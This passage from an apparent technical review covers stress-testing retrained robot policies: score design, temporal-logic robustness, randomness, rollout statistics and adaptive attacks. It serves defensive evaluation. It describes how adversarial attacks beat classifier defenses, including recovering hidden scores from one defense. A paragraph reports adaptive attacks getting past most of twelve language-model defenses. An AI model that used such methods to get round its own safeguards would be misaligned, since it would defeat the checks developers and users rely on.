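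The method does not distinguish between scenarios that never fail, since their thresholds and feedback all stay at zero. When no scenario in a batch gets positive feedback, the method restarts CMA-ES from a scenario it has already tried, so without failures it amounts to a random walk that starts near the default scene. The thresholds help once the search is finding failures, but a tester of a retrained policy may need help finding the first one.

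A simple check is to count tied scores. If 95% of the scenarios in a fresh search have the same score, the tester should treat the search as random sampling, whichever optimizer it used.

### Scores that rise toward the wrong scenarios

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can fail, because the input with the highest loss may not be a successful attack.

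Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense that tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and rejecting it if the logits change too much. An ordinary PGD attack raises the loss to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer. The detector reacts to abnormally high confidence, among other things, so raising the loss makes the attack easier to detect. The developers reported that the defense detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for altered pictures whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another category, and averaged over the noise. The classifier then gave a wrong answer every time, and the detector rejected none of the pictures.

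Q-DEG's score is the share of four rollouts that fail, except that it is reset to zero if all four fail. The reset suits the collection of training data, but it makes the score unreliable for a tester looking for the worst case, because four failures score the same as none.

If the policy fails in a scenario with probability p, and the four rollouts are independent, the average score is

E[J] = p − p⁴

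The average score peaks at 0.47, when the scenario's failure rate p is 0.63. It is only 0.14 at p = 0.95, about the same as at p = 0.14, and it is zero at p = 1. If retraining raised a scenario's failure rate from 63% to 100%, the average score would fall from 0.47 to zero, and a tester who looked only at the score would record the scenario as fixed.

Zhao and colleagues sampled 800 scenarios uniformly from the full range of every parameter and counted those in which a policy both failed and succeeded at least once. Over three trials, they found an average of 179 such scenarios for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. π0-FAST had none because it failed too consistently for any scenario to qualify, while π0.5, the strongest of the three, had the most. Zhao and colleagues explain this and use the count only to compare search methods, but a tester who took a lower count to mean a safer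 policy would rank these three in the wrong order.

The remedy is to use separate scores for training and testing. The test can use the plain failure rate, which does increase with p. But this rate is also highest in scenarios that no policy could handle, so the tester has to save the scenarios where the policy always fails and check afterward which of them are fair. Discarding all of these scenarios automatically would also discard the policy's worst mistakes.

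### Requirements in temporal logic

Falsification tools often take their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. The tool converts the requirement into a robustness value, ρ, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. (This value describes a single rollout, not the robustness of a policy over Φ.) The rules are:

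| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| v < c | c − v |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | The smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | The larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| Always A | The smallest ρ(A) over the time interval |
| Eventually A | The largest ρ(A) over the time interval |

If a quantity must always stay below 1.0 and takes the values 0.5 and 1.2, the margins are 0.5 and −0.2. The robustness value ρ is the smaller margin, −0.2, so the rollout violates the requirement by 0.2. A tester can use J = −ρ as the score, with J* = 0.

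The sign of ρ correctly separates violations from successes, but its size depends on the units. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem and illustrates it with a car whose speed must always be above 20 when its engine runs at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). This means that at every moment, either the engine must not be above 4,000 rpm or the speed must be above 20. The value at each moment is therefore the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, which is negative only when the engine is above 4,000 rpm and the speed is below 20. The table shows the values for some possible moments.

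| Engine (rpm) | Car speed | 4,000 − rpm | Speed − 20 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2,000 | −10 | 2,000 |
| 3,500 | 80 | 500 | 60 | 500 |
| 4,200 | 80 | −200 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,200 | 10 | −200 | −10 | −10 |

Slowing the car from 60 to 10 meets half the conditions for a violation, but ρ stays at 2,000. Speeding up the engine reduces ρ to 500, even though the car is going faster. A search that follows ρ will therefore press the accelerator, and the car's speed will affect ρ only when the engine is almost at 4,000 rpm. By then the search is testing scenarios with fast cars, far from the slow-car scenarios where a violation is possible.

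The effect depends on the units. If the engineer measured engine speed in thousands of rpm, the first row would have 2 for the engine and 40 for the car's speed, so the car's speed would outweigh the engine's.

Units can also make a safe rollout look dangerous. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which a car must stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds, or its engine must exceed 2,700 rpm at some point in 30 seconds. If the car reaches a speed of only 5 and the engine 1,000 rpm, the two values are 45 and −1,700, so ρ is 45. This looks close to a violation because engine values can reach 2,100, even though the car's speed is far below 50. The paper's method instead compares each value with the range of the condition that produced it. Values for the speed condition range from −70 to 50, so 45 is near the safe end.

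When "and" joins the conditions, one violation can hide another. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) considers a car that must stay within 4,000 rpm and a speed of 100. In one rollout the car broke both limits, but ρ depended only on the rpm violation because it was numerically larger. The search can still find a failure, but the score doesn't guide it toward a worse speed violation. The paper proposes a measure that accounts for all violations over the whole rollout.

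Ties can occur in temporal logic too. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) tests several requirements, including one that a car stay in a gear for a set time after shifting. The extended version, also from 2015, points out that the usual robustness value for such a requirement is always 0 or 1, because a gear is either engaged or not. The score then gives a search no guidance, however precise the simulator is.

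### One condition at a time

Even with suitable units, a search may keep violating whichever condition is easiest to violate. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied eight simulated systems with neural-network controllers and up to 30 safety conditions each. In one, a self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 meters of the center line. Each limit counts as two conditions, one for each side. In 50 trials, the falsification tool PSY-TaLiRo searched all four conditions together and violated both heading conditions but neither distance condition.

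Shi and colleagues say this happens because a search tends to return to whichever condition is easy to violate. Units probably do not explain it. If the tool measured the heading in degrees, the distance margin, which is at most 2, would almost always be the smaller number and would have directed the search.

Their own tool, Synthify, works on one condition at a time. Nine times out of ten it picks a condition at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest robustness value so far. It also replaces the neural network with a simple linear formula that imitates it, searches for violations with the formula in control, and checks each one on the real controller. If a violation doesn't occur there, Synthify adjusts the formula.

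The table compares the tools on four of the systems. A trial succeeds if it finds any violation, and coverage is the share of conditions violated at least once. Synthify succeeded in every trial on all eight systems.

| System | Conditions | PSY-TaLiRo, successful trials | PSY-TaLiRo, coverage | Synthify, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 4 | 96.2% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
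| Four-car platoon | 14 | 42.0% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% |
| Average of all eight systems | | 54.5% | 35.3% | 83.9% |

Shi and colleagues ran PSY-TaLiRo's 50 trials ten times, but it found no violations in three of the systems, so an engineer who relied on it would have passed those three controllers.

When Shi and colleagues turned off Synthify's search of one condition at a time, the tool still succeeded in every trial, but its average coverage fell from 83.9% to 46.0%. When they turned off the linear formula instead, the success rate fell to 51.7%. The separate searches therefore mainly widened the range of failures found, and the formula accounted for most of the difference in whether the tool found any. Shi and colleagues introduced the formula to save computing time and do not establish why it also finds failures that a direct search misses. A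 simpler controller may produce scores that are easier for a search to follow, much as an attacker can sometimes do better on a substitute model than on the defended one.

Coverage matters for retraining because a policy can only train on the failures that the search found. It also matters for the fresh search after retraining. Suppose that, after rescaling, the retrained car's heading margin is 0.1 in most scenarios and never reaches zero, while its distance margin is usually 1 but falls below zero in a small part of Φ. The combined value stays at 0.1 until the distance margin drops below 0.1, so it gives almost no indication that a failure is near. A separate search on distance could follow that margin down from 1.

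Other tools divide the work differently. The extended version of *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) chooses which of two conditions to pursue using a bandit algorithm, which gives more trials to options that have done well. Changing the units had little effect on the algorithm's results, but it handles only two conditions. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) trains a separate generator of test inputs for each condition. In the 2025 competition, ConBO-LS dropped each requirement once it found a violation and continued with the rest, which stops an easily violated requirement from using up the test budget.

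A tester can run a separate search for each condition without multiplying the number of rollouts, because each rollout gives the margin for every condition. The tester can record all the margins and use each rollout in every search. The record also shows which conditions the searches have barely approached.

### Defenses that disguise the score

Some classifier defenses mislead score-based attacks on purpose. These attacks typically track the correct category's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other category. They try small random changes to the input, keep those that reduce the lead, and succeed when it drops below zero. A defense can report a false lead without changing the classifier's answer.

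An earlier defense of this type, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the possible leads into intervals and, in its linear version, reverses their order within each interval. An attacker who tries to reduce the reported lead therefore increases the real one. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) bypassed AAA by switching direction whenever the attack stopped making progress.

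Their own defense is harder to follow. Let τ be the length of an interval, b its lower end and r the distance of the true lead from b. The defense reports one of two values:

b + hτ + (1 − h)r or b + hτ − hr

The choice between them alternates over narrow bands of r. With their settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true lead of 5 appears as 0.3 and a true lead of 2 appears as 3.2. An attacker whose current picture has a true lead of 5 will therefore reject one with a true lead of 2 because its lead appears larger, even though it is much closer to an error.

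Fu and colleagues tested both defenses on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended classifier had labeled correctly, allowing 2,500 queries per picture. The table gives the accuracy of one network under four versions of the same attack.

| Attack | No defense | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
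| Sometimes accepts a worse picture | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, but less often over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The defense never changes a predicted label, so every adversarial example for the undefended network also works on the defended one. The standard attack found such examples for 98.4% of the pictures, so the defended network's true accuracy under attack is at most 1.6%. Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% as the defense's worst case, but about 59 points of that figure exist only because the defense hides adversarial examples from the attack they used. That attack was weak even without the defense, since it left the undefended network at 58.1% accuracy.

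An attacker who knows τ and h can also recover the true lead from the reported value. In the interval from 0 to 6, the first formula always gives at least 1.8 and the second at most 1.8, so the attacker can tell which one the defense used. For example, a reported 3.2 must come from the first formula, so the true lead is (3.2 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2. The standard attack could then proceed as if there were no defense. None of the four attacks in the table does this, although it requires only knowledge that an adaptive attacker has by definition.

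These defenses show that a model can keep all its errors while its scores no longer guide a search to them. They are weaker evidence about robots, because a classifier produces its own scores, while a robot's tester computes J from the states in the simulator. The policy can affect J only through its behavior, and has no way to falsify a value such as the distance to an obstacle.

Suppose a mobile robot passes closer to obstacles as the light gets dimmer, until it hits one. A search that scores the closest distance can find the collision by dimming the light as long as the distance keeps shrinking. After retraining on those collisions, the robot keeps 30 cm away from every obstacle it detects, but in even dimmer light it stops detecting them and collides. The score now stays flat until the failure, so it no longer guides the search there, although retraining has made the robot safer in most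 scenarios and nobody has tried to hide the failure.

### Searching with only pass or fail

A tester who distrusts the score can search using only whether each rollout passed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted label.

A label-only attack can avoid the problem of ties by starting from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, usually far outside the perturbation bound. It then moves toward the original picture while keeping the classifier's answer wrong. If it gets within the bound, it has found an adversarial example.

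A tester could adapt this to robots by starting from a failure outside Φ, where failures are often easy to find, and moving toward the default scenario:

φ(λ) = φ_default + λ(φ_fail − φ_default)

The policy fails at λ = 1 and passes at λ = 0. The tester tries the midpoint, keeps the half with a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeats. Ten steps locate a boundary between passing and failing to within a thousandth of the original distance. If the failing side of that boundary extends into Φ, the tester has found a failure that the fresh search missed. The tester can also run the same procedure on π₀ and π₁ to measure how far retraining moved the boundary along that line.

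Each step may need several rollouts if the outcome is random, and some of the mixed scenes may need repair. A straight line can also cross several boundaries, so the tester should try many starting failures. But even many lines can miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by safe scenarios, and a pass-or-fail search gives no information about where the pocket is until a rollout lands inside it.

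## Randomness in policies and simulators

A search for the boundary between passing and failing assumes that a policy always passes or always fails a given scenario. Many robot policies pass a scenario on some runs and fail it on others. A few rollouts can then miss a real weakness, or make a weakness seem repaired when nothing has changed.

### Where the randomness comes from

Diffusion and flow-matching policies start each action from a list of random numbers, called noise, which a neural network gradually turns into a movement that suits the camera image and the instruction. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes how this affects GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. Different noise leads to a slightly different grip, which changes the next camera image and therefore the next action. As a result,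 the robot may grasp an object in one rollout and miss it in another from the same starting state.

Randomness also comes from sensor noise, from starting poses that φ does not fix, and from the simulator itself. When a physics engine runs calculations in parallel, small differences in timing and rounding can accumulate over a rollout. According to Valle and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found configurations in which up to 74% of driving tests changed their verdict between runs. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found potentially inconsistent results in about a third of the scenarios run in the driving simulator CARLA.

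Let ω stand for all the random draws in a rollout. A scenario then has a failure probability instead of a verdict:

p(φ) = probability, over ω, that a rollout of π in φ fails

Even a small p(φ) matters if the robot meets the scenario often. If p(φ) is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about random classifiers, which an attacker can sometimes fool by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

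The tester has to decide which random draws belong to φ. Dawson and colleagues include all of them, so their worst case covers the unluckiest noise as well as the hardest scene. Goel and colleagues leave out the starting poses and average each object shape's score over parallel simulations with random poses. In the rest of this section, φ excludes the random draws, and the worst case is the scenario with the highest p(φ).

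### Weaknesses that pass by luck

In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues named randomized models as the most common type that defeats gradient-free attacks. These attacks choose a direction by comparing the scores of different inputs, and random variation can easily exceed the difference between two scores. If a robot fails 30% of the time in one scenario and 35% in a slightly harder one, the tester needs about 700 rollouts of each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

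With four rollouts per scenario, the search can miss the weakness altogether. If the policy fails a scenario 30% of the time, it still has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of passing all four rollouts. The search then gives that scenario the same score as one that never fails, and discards it. The search may also rank the scenario too low. Compared with a scenario that the policy fails 10% of the time, it gets a higher failure count in only 60% of cases, the same count in 29%, and a lower count in 11%.

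Partial repairs make such misses more likely. If π₀ failed 80% of the time in a scenario, it had a 0.16% chance of passing all four rollouts there. If retraining reduces the failure probability to 30%, π₁ has a 24% chance. The policy has improved, but the same test is 150 times as likely to miss the remaining weakness.

### Repairs that never happened

The opposite error occurs when bad luck makes an ordinary scenario look dangerous. Suppose a search tries 800 scenarios and the policy fails 10% of the time in every one. The chance of three or more failures in four rollouts is

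4 · 0.1³ · 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

so about three of the 800 scenarios will appear to have a failure rate of at least 75%. The engineers retrain the policy on these three and test them again. Even if the retraining did nothing, the expected failure rate is now 10%, and the policy appears to have been repaired.

A scenario's score reflects both its true failure probability and luck, so choosing the highest scores favors scenarios in which the policy happened to fail more often than usual. On a second test, the luck is different and the average score of the chosen scenarios falls. This effect, called regression to the mean, is strongest when the search tries many scenarios with few rollouts each.

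A tester can estimate how far a score should fall. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) reports robot success rates using a Bayesian method that initially treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This gives a scenario with three failures in four rollouts an expected failure probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. But if the tester knows that failure probabilities average 10% across Φ, it is better to start from a distribution with that mean. With one such distribution, Beta(1, 9), the estimate is (3 + 1)/(4 + 10), or 29%. In the example above, where every scenario has the same probability, the estimate should fall all the way to 10%.

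The data from Zhao and colleagues show some evidence of the effect. Their held-out scenarios had to produce at least one failure in the original four rollouts, so π0.5's success rate in each was at most 75% during the search. When they reran the same policy on the held-out scenarios from randomization, it succeeded in 77.38% of rollouts. The change is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 scenarios.

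A larger comparison shows that retesting only failures can be misleading. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares π0.5 with a modified version on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of 10,030 altered robot-arm tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the benchmark uses one rollout per task.

| | Modified version passes | Modified version fails |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 passes | 7,986 | 484 |
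| π0.5 fails | 661 | 899 |

A tester who ran the modified policy only on the 1,560 tasks that π0.5 had failed would find that it passed 661 of them, or 42%. Over the whole benchmark, success rose by only 1.8 percentage points, because the modified policy also failed 484 tasks that π0.5 had passed. If the two policies were equally good, a split as uneven as 661 to 484 would occur by chance about twice in ten million comparisons, so the small improvement is real. But the table doesn't show how many of the 661 apparent repairs are due to the modification and how many to luck.

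### Running the old policy again

The control is to run π₀ again on the selected scenarios with new random draws. Let S be the average failure rate that the search measured there, and let p₀ and p₁ be the true average failure probabilities of the old and new policies. The apparent improvement is

S − p₁ = (S − p₀) + (p₀ − p₁)

The first difference on the right comes from luck in the selection, and only the second comes from retraining. The new rollouts of π₀ estimate p₀, which the tester can then compare directly with p₁. In the example with 800 scenarios, S is at least 75%, but p₀ and p₁ are both 10%, so the apparent repair comes entirely from luck in the selection.

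Both policies need the same number of rollouts, with random draws from the same distribution. The tester can give them identical starting poses to make the comparison more precise, as long as the search has not already used those poses. Zhao and colleagues reran the original policies on their held-out scenarios, so luck in choosing the scenarios does not explain the gains they report.

This control doesn't remove the bias from testing only where π₀ was weak, so the tester still needs random scenarios or a fresh search.

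Ideally, the engineers would also rerun π₀ before retraining. They could then drop scenarios where it did badly only by chance and focus the training on real weaknesses.

### Fixing the seed

A random seed is a number that determines which random numbers a program generates. With the same seed, a policy draws the same noise in every run. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to check an attack on a randomized classifier. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. Once it works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the attack weakens.

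Lucas and colleagues fixed the random seeds in DiffPure, a classifier defense that adds random noise to each picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Against the same type of attack, the original defense kept 88% accuracy, a version with one fixed noise pattern kept 67%, and a version that alternated between two patterns kept 83%. With three patterns, accuracy matched that of the original. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal, which involves no randomness once the noise is fixed. The 21-point difference between the original and the one-pattern version could be real protection, because a perturbation that works with one noise pattern may fail with another, or the randomness could have made the attack less effective.

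For a robot, the tester can hold the policy's noise, the starting poses and the sensor noise fixed, and repeat the search. If the search now finds failures it missed before, random variation was probably hiding them. If it still finds nothing, the search may be failing for another reason, such as an uninformative score, or the policy may have improved.

A failure found under one seed may be due to chance, so the tester has to rerun the scenario with new seeds. If a policy fails 10% of the time in every scenario, a fixed-seed search over 800 scenarios may find about 80 that fail on every repetition with that seed, even though none is unusually dangerous. A compromise is to average over a small set of seeds during the search, then confirm the failures with other seeds.

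Running a policy twice with the same seed also shows whether the simulator is random. Valle and colleagues tested a wheeled robot whose results varied with delays in image processing and in messages between programs. The policy's seed does not control these delays, so different outcomes under the same seed suggest that the randomness comes from the simulator or the surrounding software.

Fixing the seed is different from giving the policy the same noise at every step. With a fixed seed, the noise still varies from step to step, and each rollout repeats a sequence the policy could have drawn in normal use. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, instead reused one list of random numbers for every action. On a simulated task of picking up a cube, the ordinary policy succeeded 38.5% of the time, while the policy with constant noise succeeded from about 5% to nearly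 100% of the time, depending on the list. A tester who held the noise constant could therefore be measuring a much better or much worse policy than the one that will run on the robot.

### Where to spend the rollouts

With a fixed budget, running more rollouts per scenario means testing fewer scenarios. Suppose the policy fails 30% of the time in weak scenarios, which make up 1% of Φ, and 1.7% of the time in the rest. A tester has 3,200 rollouts and draws scenarios at random.

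With four rollouts per scenario, the tester can try 800 scenarios, about eight of which are weak. About six of the weak scenarios fail at least once, but so do more than 50 of the others, and four rollouts are too few to tell the two groups apart reliably.

A better plan is to run 2,000 scenarios once each. About 20 are weak, and about six of these fail, out of about 40 failures in total. The tester then reruns each of the 40 failed scenarios 30 times, using the remaining 1,200 rollouts. A weak scenario fails about nine of these reruns, while the others rarely fail more than two. This plan catches as many weak scenarios as the first and also identifies them. The estimate of each scenario's failure probability should use only the 30 reruns, because the tester selected the scenario for failing its first rollout.

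Valle and colleagues use a similar approach to shorten tests that trigger failures. Their basic method runs every shortened version 30 times. A faster method runs most versions once and saves the 30 runs for later confirmation, which significantly reduced computing time on three of five robot-arm tasks. They also tried 50 runs per check, but a single search could then take more than 24 hours.

Sequential halving extends the idea over several rounds. It gives every candidate a few rollouts, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more, and repeats. Patil and colleagues use it to search for noise that makes a policy succeed, and found that it made the cross-entropy method more efficient. A tester could use it to look for the scenarios with the highest failure rates. With 3,200 rollouts, the rounds might look like this:

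| Round | Scenarios | New rollouts per scenario | Rollouts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| 3 | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 16 | 800 |

The last 50 scenarios have 30 rollouts each. The method is weakest in the first round, where a scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 49% chance of passing both rollouts. If most scenarios pass both, the method must choose among them at random. The winners' scores also include some luck, so Patil and colleagues retest their best noise on starting states that the search did not use.

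### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows which failure probabilities are compatible with the results. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well with few trials. For k failures in n rollouts, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Nine failures in 30 rollouts give a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48% for the failure rate. That is enough to show that the scenario is worse than one with a 2% failure rate, but not to determine whether the policy fails there a fifth or nearly half of the time. If a tester computes such intervals for 40 scenarios, about two will not contain the true failure rate, by chance alone.

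Robot studies often use too few trials to measure the differences they are studying. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs each policy ten times per task and warns that a success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 points in either direction. It recommends at least 100 rollouts to draw conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an audit that found that many improvements reported on LIBERO, the benchmark family that Zhao and colleagues also used, were not statistically significant.

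A comparison takes fewer rollouts if both policies face the same scenarios. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), detecting a 20-point difference at the usual standards takes 57 matched pairs, although the number depends on how often the policies disagree.

If you run an ordinary significance test after every rollout and stop once the difference looks significant, you are more likely to get a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a sequential test that allows repeated checks while controlling the error rate. It stops early when one policy is clearly better and continues when the two are close. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures finer than success and failure.

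*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) points out that a test may find no significant effect either because the condition is harmless or because the experiment was too small. To show that retraining did no damage, a tester has to set the largest acceptable increase in failures beforehand and collect enough rollouts to rule out a larger one.

### Zero failures

The formula for random scenarios that all miss a failure also works for rollouts. If n independent rollouts produce no failures, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability:

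p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Rollouts without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

A scenario that has passed four rollouts could therefore still fail half the time. The bounds also require independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated, for example because of a shared setup or operator, and a thousand runs with the same seed would count as one trial.

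The scope of the bound depends on how the tester chose the scenarios. A thousand rollouts of one scenario bound p(φ) for that scenario. If the tester draws a new scenario for each rollout, the bound applies to the average of p(φ) over the distribution of scenarios. If the tester instead runs 100 rollouts in each of ten random scenarios, the total is still 1,000, but the sample contains only ten scenarios. The results are then consistent with the policy always failing in up to 26% of Φ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of rollouts.

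Even with 1,000 different scenarios, an average failure rate below 0.3% doesn't show how often the policy fails in the worst one. The average is 0.3% whether p(φ) is 0.3% everywhere, 30% in 1% of Φ and zero elsewhere, or 100% in 0.3% of Φ and zero elsewhere. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines simulated and real trials to get tighter confidence intervals, but these are also for average performance over a distribution of environments.

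## Searches designed for the retrained policy

More rollouts make the measured failure rate more precise, but only in the scenarios that the search tries. An adaptive search uses knowledge of how the engineers retrained the policy to choose those scenarios. The idea comes from research on classifiers, where many developers called their attacks adaptive even though the attacks did not suit the defense they were testing.

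### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

Hardly any developers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the results had become reliable, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from recent conferences again. They got past all thirteen using existing techniques, and for most of them they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

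Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping attacks as simple as possible. They also describe six more specific themes:

1. Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing, if gradients can pass through it.
2. Find the parts that matter. A complicated defense may depend on only one or two components, and an attack on those alone is easier to optimize.
3. Change the attack's goal if that makes it easier, for instance by aiming for one particular wrong category.
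4. Use a consistent loss.
5. Try several optimizers, including some that use no gradients.
6. When combining a defense with adversarial training, train on a strong adaptive attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that none of its six themes applies to more than seven of the thirteen defenses, so no single attack strategy would have broken them all.

One of the thirteen is the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues beat by matching an ordinary picture's logits. Its developers had already tested it with PGD and EOT, and few of the attacks succeeded. To see why, Tramèr and colleagues started from the detector's formula. Let m(x) be the predicted category's lead, meaning its logit minus that of some other category. The detector rejects x if, for any other category,

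m(x) − E[m(x + δ)] > τ

where δ is random noise and τ is a threshold. An ordinary picture passes because noise hardly reduces its lead. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the analysis by Tramèr and colleagues. With τ = 3, only the first and last pictures pass.

| Picture | Lead | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Altered by PGD | 30 | 15 | 15 |
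| Altered just enough to cause an error | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| Altered by PGD with EOT | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Altered to resemble an ordinary picture's logits | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Attacks that look for the smallest possible change avoid PGD's abnormally large lead, but noise easily undoes their effect. Adding EOT to PGD makes the error more stable but leaves the lead too large. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a successful attack would need both a normal lead and normal resistance to noise. They therefore took an ordinary picture x_t from another category and minimized

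‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the list of logits. Against this first version, the detector still caught 17% of the altered pictures when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. Adding EOT to the new objective brought that to zero. EOT had failed for the developers because they had applied it to the wrong objective.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defenses for language models. Developers had usually tested these defenses on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack run with little computation. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defenses, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority. Against two defenses, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time,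 while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of the twelve defenses involved training the model on existing attacks, much as engineers retrain a robot on failures they have found, and the adapted attacks got past those too.

### What a tester knows about a retrained policy

Classifier defenses often add a component that an attacker can study, but retraining a robot policy may change only its weights. The tester then has to work from the record of the retraining.

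| What the tester knows | What might be wrong | What to search |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired scenarios | The repair doesn't extend much beyond them | Scenarios at the edge of the repaired region and further out |
| The parameters that the training search held fixed | The policy has never met other values | Other values of those parameters |
| The training data | The policy copies a few successful movements | Scenes that require a different movement |
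| The added recovery behavior | It starts too late or in the wrong situation | Scenes that trigger it with little time or space |
| The score | The policy improved only on what the score measures | The same scenarios with a different score |

For the first row, a tester can reuse the formula for mixing two scenarios, φ(λ), with the default scene at λ = 0 and a repaired scenario φᵢ at λ = 1. Setting λ above 1 then goes past the repair. If φᵢ moved the bowl by 10 cm and dimmed the light by 30%, then λ = 1.2 moves the bowl by 12 cm and dims the light by 36%. The tester can start searches from several such points within Φ. If π₁ succeeds at λ = 1 but fails at λ = 1.2, it has learned little beyond the repaired scenario.

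For the second row, whether a failure refutes the engineers' claim depends on what Φ includes. If they claim only that the policy works under one camera position, a failure under another is outside Φ and doesn't refute the claim. If Φ includes other camera positions and the training search held the camera still to save time, a failure under one of those positions does refute it.

For the fourth row, suppose the engineers taught the robot to back away and try again after a missed grasp. The tester could put an obstacle behind the gripper or make the object slip near the end of the rollout.

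Repairing one step of a task can also expose failures in later steps. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a policy for canning meat. As the policy got better at taking the jar out of the cabinet, more rollouts reached the steps of opening the jar and fetching the sausage, where the policy failed in new ways. A tester can search for failures in these later steps directly by starting each rollout just after the repaired step.

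In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) add two networks to a robot policy, one that flags suspicious sensor readings and another that corrects them. They evaluated this defense on four known types of attack and describe its random parts as "a natural barrier" to attackers. Randomness has often only appeared to protect classifiers, so a tester should average over it here. The detector flags a reading when its reconstruction differs from the reading by more than a threshold. An adaptive search would look for disturbances that keep the difference below this threshold and still make the robot fall.

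### Retrained players and new opponents

The clearest evidence on second searches comes from games, where a learned opponent replaces the scenario. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues then kept the runner's weights fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had needed.

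The new blocker won 86% of games without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it, so the blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

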